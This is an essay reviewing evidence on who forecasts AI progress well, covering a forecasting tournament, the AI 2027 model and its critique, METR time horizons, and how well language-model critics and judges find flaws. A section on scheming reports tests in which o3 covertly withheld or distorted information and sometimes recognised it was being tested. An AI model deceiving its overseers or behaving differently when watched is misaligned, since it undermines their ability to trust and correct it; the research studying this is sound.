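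Very small probabilities are also hard to put into numbers. The Institute asked several hundred members of the public the same questions, and their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%. When it asked again after showing them a list of unlikely events with known probabilities, the median fell to one in 30 million. Some people seem to have picked the lowest number on the list, since they did so again when the researchers changed the list. Superforecasters are more used to probabilities, so their answers would probably change less, but Karger said in 2024 that nobody had yet tried this on them or on the experts.

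### The first 38 results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. It found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored at about the tournament's 3rd percentile.

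Both groups underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probability each had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
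| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying these likelihood ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved in the same three years, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. A combined ratio somewhat above the two-to-four range for single outcomes seems more reasonable, and that is still enough to take the experts more seriously on the speed of AI progress.

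The experts' better forecasts on AI don't show that experts understand technology better in general, because climate experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and climate experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was, and the experts were again further off. Perhaps people who specialise in a technology tend to expect more from it, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI and less accurate in climate. The undergraduates in the COVID-19 replication study similarly benefited from optimism.

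Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and continuing the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suited these rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat continuing the trend.

An overseer who wants forecasts about the next few years of AI should therefore ask several forecasters, take the median forecast, and compare it with the trend.

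### What accuracy says about the long run

The correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about each long-run risk were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate forecasters had all agreed that extinction was likely, or that it was unlikely, that would have been a reason to trust their forecasts about 2100.

One reading is that forecasting skill doesn't settle whose view on extinction to trust. Accurate forecasters disagree about extinction as much as inaccurate ones do, so someone who wants to defer to the accurate ones still has to choose among them. Even a strong correlation between accuracy and views on extinction would have helped only if skill at predicting next year's benchmark scores also applied to unprecedented events.

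Alternatively, the 38 questions may have been a poor test, though probably not mainly because there were too few. If they measured skill as consistently as the Good Judgment Project's questions did, 38 questions would have a reliability of about 0.7. With 169 people, a true correlation of up to about 0.2 could then go unnoticed, but a strong one should have shown up. The real test was weaker than this because people could skip questions and several answers depended on the same thing. The superforecasters had also been selected for skill, so their skill levels were similar.

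The bigger problem is that the short-run questions were so unlike the question of extinction. Before the results came in, Karger noted that people who disagreed about extinction had made surprisingly similar short-run forecasts, and warned that the results might reveal little. An exponential curve looks almost flat near its start, so someone who expects explosive change and someone who expects very little can make nearly the same forecast for next year and get nearly the same score.

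Both readings are partly right, but the second seems more important for extinction risk. The groups disagreed about AI progress, and the outcomes now known favour the experts. Those outcomes provide much less evidence about whether powerful AI would kill everyone, which is the source of most of the disagreement.

Reciprocal scoring, which rates people on how well they predict other people's forecasts, was meant to fill this gap. Those who scored best gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction caused by AI. The median was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters overall. Among the top-scoring experts it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for experts overall, but only five people were in that top group. Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored better than experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Being able to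 predict colleagues' forecasts is useful, but those forecasts could all be wrong.

The disagreement may matter less for some decisions. When the Institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share. A critic who thinks a 3% estimate is badly argued can still agree that the problem deserves more work.

### Forecasts since the tournament

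The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys experts, superforecasters and the public about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project, which records people's reasons as well as their probabilities. Comments on the Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe a mistake in how it had presented early results from a question that involved predicting other panellists' views. Finding the mistake took careful reading but no skill at predicting AI. A blogger called titotal explained it in detail, and the Institute revised its report.

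In April and May 2026, the panel again answered a question about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade and 8 is the technology of a century. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the average for experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups roughly halved. Watching AI improve for nine months seems to have brought the groups closer together than arguing for four months did in 2022, although this question was about importance and not danger.

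Both groups may still be underestimating AI progress. The panel predicted the length of software task that the best AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, with length measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

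AI systems are now among the best forecasters. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters narrowly beat a team of the ten best bots, but the difference was not statistically significant. A year earlier, the professionals had won clearly. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says researchers now need to learn how AI forecasters' accuracy declines on less traditional kinds of question, a problem that is also unsolved for human superforecasters. AI forecasters are much easier to test than humans, because one system can check hundreds of papers for planted errors and forecast hundreds of events in a day, although the forecasts still can't be scored until the outcomes are known.

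## Have careful critics of AI claims made accurate predictions about AI?

People who argue about AI in public could provide a more direct test than forecasting tournaments. A useful case needs a critic who has published a criticism of the method or evidence behind a claim about AI, and who has also made a prediction whose date has passed. In the best-known disputes, only a forum commenter and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus clearly meet both conditions as of late 2026. Most careful critics have made no dated forecast, or one that isn't due yet.

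There are so few cases that who picks them matters a lot. People remember critics whose targets failed or succeeded spectacularly. Critics can also protect their records by never forecasting. And the people who grade the forecasts usually have their own views about AI.

### The errors in AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent. The group supported the scenario with a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. In June 2025, titotal, the blogger who would later find the mistake in the expert panel's results, criticized the model in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), after going through both the code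 and the write-up.

The model extends METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes with a given success rate (here 80%). The authors gave about 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take:

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10 × T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

This never exceeds 10 × T, however large n gets. AI 2027 sets T at 4.5 months, so the horizon becomes infinite within 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or a nanosecond. titotal accepted that such a curve could be a fair approximation for a short period, but found almost no evidence for choosing it. Another curve fitted METR's 11 data points equally well and reached a horizon of only a few months by 2030.

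titotal also found plainer mistakes:

- The model assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research. Run backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although one of its own authors had put the speed-up at 3–30%.
- The write-up fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but the simulations used the forecasters' own guesses instead.
- The authors had shared a graph of their prediction that didn't come from the model.

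Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, agreed with several of these points and paid titotal $500. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* reports that fixing the research speed-up delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. Fixing everything that titotal and another critic had raised, along with a few problems the authors had found themselves, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

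The criticism was largely right, and it mattered. titotal made at least one false accusation, that the write-up had left out an important parameter, and apologised for it. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* expresses gratitude for the critique but argues that it sometimes went too far in demanding that curves match past data. That is still a very good record for an article almost as long as the document it criticised.

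### What happened to the forecast

The flawed model has done better than the critique might lead people to expect. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that the quantities they had forecast were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. By August 2026, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 70–90%. The group was grading its own predictions, but most of them were specific enough for others to check.

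The time horizon itself was almost exactly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that it advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the actual model, though at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph. A rough calculation supports this. If the horizon had started at 15 minutes in April 2025 and doubled every seven months, as METR's long-run trend suggested, it would have reached about 50 minutes a year later. The curve that titotal criticised gives just under two hours, before adding any speed-up from AI-assisted research. The best model METR had tested by early May 2026 had a horizon of just over three hours.

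This doesn't show that the curve was well chosen. An exponential curve with a constant doubling time of about three and a half months, which METR had measured for 2024–2025, fits about as well and never becomes infinite. METR also changed its set of tasks in January 2026, and its estimates for the best models are rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon at a 50% success rate was estimated at about 12 hours but could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

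In November 2026, the authors moved their forecasts back to 2027. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the original scenario. Even the most aggressive version of the authors' latest model, less than three months old, had given such a speed-up a probability below 4%. The model was wrong again, this time because it underestimated the speed-up. However, METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

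None of this can be scored against titotal, who wrote, "I am not going to propose an alternate model." titotal thought that precise dates would only make people overconfident, and said a separate scenario, *Slopworld 2035*, was not a forecast. In the critique, titotal does confidently claim that a "software-only singularity", in which AI rapidly improves AI software without much more hardware, won't work. But the claim has no date, and November's evidence of faster progress doesn't settle whether it is right.

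Commenters asked what people should use instead. titotal had advised making plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland agreed, but said that choosing such plans requires at least a vague idea of how likely the possibilities are, and that titotal had never said how likely AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most mental work) was by 2030. Another commenter defended titotal, saying people could consider many different models and give this one very little weight. *The practical value of flawed models* accepted the criticisms but defended using imperfect models. Someone deciding whether to start law school needs some view of the next five years, and titotal's excellent critique mostly gives them reason not to get it from AI 2027.

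### A forecast in a forum comment

In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter, β-redex, pointed out that AI 2027's graph showed a horizon of four hours by the end of the year. This seemed to β-redex like strong evidence against AI 2027's model, and they couldn't see how any AI system would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon that year. None did, and even the following spring's record of just over three hours was slightly short of that.

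Another commenter, Aaron Staley, noted that AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the end of that month. The best score at the time was about 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo later confirmed that progress on this test had been surprisingly slow.

β-redex's forecast was right, but the conclusion drawn from it was wrong. The four-hour figure came from the mistaken graph, and the horizon was on pace with the model itself. titotal had already explained the difference between the two in June. Even a correct forecast can mislead people about a theory if the theory didn't predict what they think it did.

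### Benchmarks and real work

ErnestScribbler (2026) also challenges METR's time horizons directly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* objects that METR estimates a task's length from how long successful people took and treats the estimate as exact. This ignores people who failed, and the uncertainty when very few people tried a task. The objection is correct, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, so correcting this flaw makes AI look more capable. The trend could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people.

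A more serious criticism is that these tasks are unlike real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on AI performance inside those companies. Estimates of METR's 80% horizon based on the models' general benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as on Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario's forecast was more than 100 times as long as the horizon at either company. This is strong evidence against treating a benchmark horizon as the length of job people can hand to an AI, but weaker evidence against AI 2027's forecast of the benchmark itself, which was on pace.

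METR had found a similar gap in the best-known experiment to favour sceptics. For its 2025 trial, METR recruited 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks on large open-source projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Experts in economics predicted a cut of 39%, and experts in machine learning 38%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (the plausible range was 2–39%), but the developers still believed afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster.

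Critics replied that 16 developers were too few, that more than half had never used the main AI tool before, and that people who know their own code so well gain the least from help. These were fair reasons not to apply the result to all programmers, and METR had given similar warnings. But they don't excuse the experts' forecasts, which were about these developers and got even the direction of the result wrong.

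The slowdown may not have lasted long. In February 2026, METR reported early figures from a follow-up, in which developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less. Both estimates were consistent with no effect, but METR thought the real gains were probably larger, because many developers were refusing to submit tasks that they might have to do without AI. A sceptic who correctly predicted that AI would slow these developers down in early 2025 would probably have been wrong to expect the same a year later.

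### Marcus, Narayanan and Kapoor

Marcus has argued for years that language models are unreliable and that making them bigger won't fix this. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he criticised the evidence that larger models would keep improving, arguing that better scores at predicting text don't amount to understanding. He also suggested that deep learning might already be close to diminishing returns. Part of his criticism has held up well, since models still make things up, but the suggestion about diminishing returns has not.

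Marcus's later record is mixed. He correctly predicted, contrary to Elon Musk, that AGI would not arrive in 2025. But when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would make rapid progress in mathematics, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Benjamin Todd's 2026 review, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. The AGI prediction was fairly easy, since most experts would have agreed with it. The mathematics forecast is better evidence of Marcus's judgement because informed people disagreed about it, although it is only one forecast.

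The predictions of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are harder to score. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that benchmarks are a poor measure of usefulness and that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because people and organisations adopt new technology slowly. AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, as they would expect. But Todd notes that most forecasters expected the same, so this barely favours Narayanan and Kapoor's view over others.

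They also made the bolder prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They set no deadline, but professional forecasters' lead over the best bots had almost disappeared by the summer 2026 contest.

### The dispute over scheming

The clearest dispute of this kind within AI safety is about scheming, which means an AI covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes, read human intentions into what the animals did, and had no clear theory to test. Summerfield and colleagues saw the same problems in research on scheming, along with a lack of proper control conditions.

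Much of this criticism was fair, and later work partly addressed it. In September 2025, OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research published tests covering a wide range of situations instead of a few striking transcripts. OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, such as withholding or distorting relevant information, in 13% of tests. After training designed to prevent this, the rate was 0.4%. But the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

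The new results don't refute Summerfield and colleagues, who asked for better evidence and didn't predict that it would be negative. Readers who took their paper as a reason to think that models don't deceive people were making the argument from fallacy, which treats a claim as false because an argument for it is bad. The rates also don't show whether the models had anything like an intention to deceive, and that question was a large part of the original complaint.

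### Did everyone underestimate AI?

Todd's review covers far more forecasts than these disputes involve, although most of the forecasters weren't known as critics. Todd concludes that almost everyone expected too little progress between spring 2025 and autumn 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd says that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

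| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (very hard mathematics) by end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) by end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon by end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
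| Share of work tasks done with AI help by end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median: about 2054; Todd: 7% chance by end of 2027 | September 2026 |

On the first two questions, Todd was more bullish than most of the other forecasters and still guessed far too low.

Todd had a reason to conclude that AI companies' hype was justified. In March 2025, he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many people accused him of believing the hype. But he openly counts his own errors, including a forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' revenue, which may turn out too high. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, this already seemed much too conservative to her.

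Other reviews found errors in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of predictions for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, but too high on SWE-bench Verified, where Lifland and Kokotajlo report a forecast of 88% and a result of 81%. An earlier analysis for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a tournament underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated other measures, such as the computing power used.

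Choosing different forecasts can reverse the conclusion. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects 12 of the "loudest" public predictions about AI. Five had been settled by August 2026, and only one of them had come true, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025 and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Someone who doubted every loud prediction would have been right about four of the five, even though Todd is right that most ordinary forecasts were too low.

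### Does it matter which side the critic is on?

Sorting the critics by whether their criticisms and forecasts were right gives a very short table:

| Critic and target | Criticism | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| β-redex on AI 2027 | Right about the graph, wrong about the model | Right |
| Marcus on AGI in 2025 | Right | Right |
| Marcus on larger models, 2022 | Partly right | Wrong |
| Marcus on AI in mathematics, 2025 | Wrong | Wrong |
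| Narayanan and Kapoor on benchmarks | Largely right | Right so far, no deadline |
| titotal on AI 2027 | Mostly right | None |
| Summerfield and colleagues on scheming | Largely right | None |

Nobody could calculate a useful correlation from these seven rows, because three are about the same man and the two most thorough critiques came with no forecast.

The subject of a forecast seems to have mattered more than the quality of the criticism behind it. Sceptics did well when they doubted that AI would quickly replace workers or meet a chief executive's deadline, and badly when they doubted that benchmark scores and mathematical ability would keep rising. A careless sceptic or a careless enthusiast would have got roughly the same results overall as a careful sceptic, and the enthusiast would have predicted benchmark scores better than most experts.

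There are even fewer cases of people who carefully criticised *sceptical* claims and then made forecasts. The closest is Todd, whose case that progress would continue held up better than the doubts about it. His forecasts were mostly more accurate than other people's, though usually still too low. This might mean that critics of sceptical claims have better judgement, but they would look better anyway over an 18-month period in which AI improved unusually fast. If progress had stalled in 2025, the critics of AI claims would have looked better instead, even if everyone's skills were the same.

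Critics of AI 2027 are also hard to classify, because it is optimistic about AI capabilities but pessimistic about the consequences for people. Benchmark results can test only its capability forecasts, so a critic could have a poor record on capabilities and still be right about the danger.

More forecasts can be checked at the end of 2027. The critic's *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that AI will not outperform most AI researchers or coders by then, or substantially speed up software projects. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks this is unlikely. He argues that METR's findings at Anthropic are evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but not that the speedup will soon produce AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. He says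 that may depend on collecting data in other fields. He also thinks part of the speedup comes from Anthropic's researchers having more computing power for experiments.

If such AI doesn't arrive by then, someone who gave it a 50% chance will have a Brier score of 0.25 on that question, and someone who gave it 5% will have 0.0025. That would favour the sceptics, but only on one question. Testing whether the better critics are also the better forecasters would require each of them to give probabilities on several dozen questions.

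## Are language models that find flaws also good at judging what is true?

Researchers can quickly test a language model on thousands of questions with known answers, while getting several dozen forecasts from every human critic would take a long time. Results so far suggest that finding flaws and judging well are linked in models too, though not reliably. Models that are better at solving problems are usually better at judging other models' solutions. Language models also find many real flaws in papers, but they are much worse at deciding whether a whole research plan is sound. Automated forecasts of which findings will replicate are only somewhat better than guessing.

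### Producing, discriminating and critiquing

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) separated three easily confused abilities: producing an answer, discriminating and critiquing. They trained models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise the summaries. One text was about a quiet king who does all the work himself and turns out to be Steve from the video game Minecraft. A summary of the story's setting described a medieval kingdom. Writing that summary is producing an answer, saying that it contains a flaw is discriminating, and saying that it should have mentioned the video game is critiquing.

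Discriminating between good and bad answers is very close to object-level judgement in mathematics, because the answer is itself the claim, but discriminating between good and bad summaries or scientific papers only means judging the quality of the work.

To compare the three abilities on one scale, Saunders and colleagues looked at how good the resulting answers were:

- **Producing:** the model gives one answer.
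- **Discriminating:** the model gives two answers and picks the one it thinks is less likely to contain a flaw.
- **Critiquing:** the model gives two answers and criticises both. A person judges whether each criticism is valid and how serious it is, and the answer with the less serious criticism wins.

Suppose a model gets 60% of its answers right. A perfect judge choosing between two attempts at each question would get 84% right, since both attempts would be wrong only 16% of the time. If choosing by the model's own verdicts gets 74% right and choosing by its critiques gets 70%, discriminating beats producing by 14 points and critiquing by 4. The 4-point gap suggests that the model can tell that some answers are wrong but can't explain why.

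In the experiments, models were almost always better at picking between two answers (discriminating) than at giving one. They were also better at discriminating than at critiquing on the summaries and a logic puzzle, but worse on addition and reading comprehension. On the summaries, the gap between discriminating and critiquing was about the same for small and large models. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may detect problems that they don't put into words.

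They also suggested that a model might recognise a summary's author from the writing style and have learned that this author makes a lot of mistakes. It could then correctly reject the summary without detecting any particular flaw. A person also threw out the invalid criticisms, so false alarms didn't lower the model's critiquing score.

Newer models can also correct an error without mentioning it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the working of models that reason in writing before they answer. On grade-school maths problems, three versions of DeepSeek-R1 left the mistake uncorrected in their working but still gave the right final answer 55–78% of the time, and openly corrected it less than 6% of the time. In one case the working arrived at $20, and the model then correctly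 answered $18. The models didn't seem to be just solving the problem again, because they could still recover when the researchers hid the question. A small Qwen model openly corrected many more of the mistakes, 43% on these problems and 82% on harder ones.

When the DeepSeek models made their own mistakes on the grade-school problems, they still got the final answer right only about 7–11% of the time. This may be because a model's own mistakes tend to come on problems it doesn't understand, while a planted mistake can come on a problem it would have solved. Tests with planted errors may therefore overestimate how well a critic will find natural ones.

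Judges can also reach correct verdicts without good reasons. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), reviewers read judge models' reasoning about other models' solutions. They considered 30–75% of one weak judge's correct rejections "lucky", meaning the judge hadn't done the work that would justify them. When some of the judges wrongly approved computer programs, they had usually just restated the other model's claims as if that were checking. An overseer who looks only at a judge's success rate could miss this, and luck may not carry over to new problems.

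### Do solving and judging improve together?

Models that are better at finding flaws also tend to be better at judging what is true, but the link depends on how hard the problem is. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on both solving problems and judging solutions, using 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Better solvers were generally better judges, most clearly on problems of medium difficulty. On very easy or very hard problems, a strong judge sometimes did no better than a weak one.

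Judges were also worse at detecting mistakes made by stronger models. This is a problem for AI safety because overseers most need help checking the most capable systems. A critic that does well on current models may do worse on their successors.

The link is weaker for individual questions. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models as judges on 21 tasks. The judges initially appeared to do far better on questions they could answer themselves. For example, Llama 3.1 405B scored 89 out of 100 when judging answers to exam questions it had got right, and 33 for those it had got wrong.

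Most of that difference came from the answers being judged. The models that wrote them were right more often on questions the judge could also answer, and the judges approved too many answers, on average 11–22 percentage points more than were correct. A judge that approves nearly everything will score well on easy questions and badly on hard ones, even if it never uses its own knowledge. After allowing for this, Lin and colleagues found only a weak link between answering a question correctly and judging someone else's answer to it correctly.

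The correlation rose by an average of 0.35 when each judge answered the question first and used its own answer as a guide. But the verdict then depends more on the judge's own answer, so a judge that is wrong about a question may reject a correct answer to it.

General capability probably explains part of the pattern across models, since better-trained models tend to be better at everything. It can't be the whole explanation, because the same model can judge well in one subject and no better than guessing in another. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) measured how well four judges could tell good answers from bad, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. DeepSeek-V4-flash solved 73% of a set of graduate-level science questions and scored 0.76 as a judge of answers to them. It solved only 8% of a set of mathematics problems and scored 0.31 as a judge there. The other judges scored near 0.5 on mathematics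 they couldn't do and 0.67–0.80 on factual questions. So an overseer should test a critic model on the subject it will review instead of relying on its general reputation.

Other evidence suggests that a model can judge critiques well even if it answers most questions wrong. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), eight models answered questions and judged critiques of answers, and the much stronger GPT-5.4 decided who was right. The old GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5.4 agreed with 95% of its verdicts on critiques. Across all eight models, the share of correct answers ranged from 16% to 99%, while agreement with GPT-5.4 on critiques ranged only from 88% to 96%.

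These models may have had an easier task. Checking a specific counterexample can take much less skill than deciding whether a whole solution is right, just as it's easier to confirm that a number is divisible by 17 than to find its factors. High agreement can also be misleading if most critiques deserve the same verdict, because a judge who always gives that verdict will usually be right. But it seems possible for a weak model to check a strong critic's objection if the objection is specific enough.

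However, checking isn't always easier than answering. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes one study that found no difference between the two on factual questions, and another in which models were better at producing answers than at checking them. Saunders and colleagues gave the example of how to solve climate change, where evaluating a proposal would raise difficult economic questions that depend on predicting the effects of climate change.

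Models may have particular trouble checking their own work. A model might favour its own style, or it might use the same mistaken standards to write an answer and to judge it. If the standards are the problem, hiding who wrote the work wouldn't help, but using a critic from a different developer might. Zhou and colleagues mention another team's finding that models are particularly effective at checking work from a different model family.

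### How developers train critics

A laboratory that trains a model to find more flaws may hope that the model's verdicts will improve too. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. One model, the actor, solves a maths problem. A second model, the critic, labels the solution right or wrong and gives feedback, and the actor then revises its answer.

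The obvious reward for the critic is whether the revised answer is correct, since useful feedback should lead to better answers. But this reward doesn't depend on what the critic said about the first answer:

| First answer | Critic's verdict | Revised answer | Reward for useful feedback | Reward for correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 1 | 0 |
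| Wrong | Right | Right | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, the critic raises a false alarm and the actor ignores it. In the third, the critic misses the mistake but the actor fixes it anyway. The critic gets full reward in both cases. In the last row, the critic correctly flags the answer as wrong, but the actor can't fix it, so the critic gets no reward.

Xi and colleagues tried three versions of this reward. Two produced overly cautious critics, which encouraged the actor to keep its answers. The third gave the most credit for turning wrong answers into right ones and produced aggressive critics, which fixed more mistakes but also led the actor to change more correct answers. Each version made the critic better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other kind.

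Their solution has two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward only for correct verdicts. In the second, it also earns one for useful feedback:

reward = (1 if the revised answer is right) + 0.2 × (1 if the verdict is right) − a penalty for drifting from the first-stage critic

The table compares this method with two earlier ones, Retroformer and CTRL, which reward only useful feedback. All the critics began by imitating examples. MATH contains competition problems and AQuA contains multiple-choice algebra questions.

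| Critic's training | MATH: revised answers right | MATH: verdicts right | AQuA: revised answers right | AQuA: verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 44.2% | 66.5% | 46.5% | 62.0% |
| Retroformer | 44.5% | 65.1% | 51.2% | 58.4% |
| CTRL | 46.1% | 69.3% | 53.5% | 62.2% |
| Critique-RL | 48.6% | 82.8% | 56.7% | 69.9% |

On AQuA, Retroformer improved the actor's answers by almost five percentage points while making the critic's verdicts worse. A developer who looked only at the answers would think the critic had become a better judge.

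Gains in judgement can also disappear in later training. After the first stage, the critic's verdicts on AQuA were right 68.2% of the time. When Xi and colleagues ran the second stage without the reward for verdicts or the penalty for drifting, accuracy fell to 61.6%, about the same as before any reinforcement learning.

But training the critic's verdicts seems to have improved its feedback. In a separate test, Xi and colleagues supplied the correct verdicts, so the critics only had to give useful feedback. The critic trained in two stages still did best. In these experiments, better judgement helped criticism more than the other way round.

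The models were small and the problems had known answers, which the first stage needs. In AI safety, there is no known answer to "Is this model safe to release?" Developers could use questions whose answers will be known later, such as whether a result will hold up in a rerun. If they reward only feedback that people find useful, without also rewarding correct verdicts, they may get a critic that is helpful but judges poorly. They should also be careful about telling a critic to object to everything. Hou, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When to Critique*, found that indiscriminate critique led models to change answers that were already sound, although they tested mainly on the much older GPT-3.5.

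### How many flaws do models find?

No single system caught more than 71 of the 100 errors that Litvak planted in psychology papers, but eleven systems together caught 93. Combining models helps because they find different errors. Running the same model three times didn't find additional errors.

The drawback of this approach is the number of comments. The eleven systems made 3,641 between them, or about 364 per paper, though many were presumably duplicates. Litvak didn't check them for false alarms. More comments didn't always mean more catches. When GPT-5.5 used more reasoning, its comments fell from 704 to 512 while its catches rose from 66 to 71.

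The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, along with the details of their preregistered plan. A careful reviewer would have asked whether the researchers had run analyses they didn't report. This weakness matters in AI safety because an overseer often needs to know which tests a developer didn't run or didn't report.

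Models did worse on the 713 fatal flaws in *FLAWS*. GPT-5, the best of the five models tested, found 39.1% of them with ten guesses per paper and 19.2% with three. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 21.5% with ten. These models are more than a year old, so current ones would probably do better. The comparison with Litvak's results also isn't exact, because his systems could make any number of comments.

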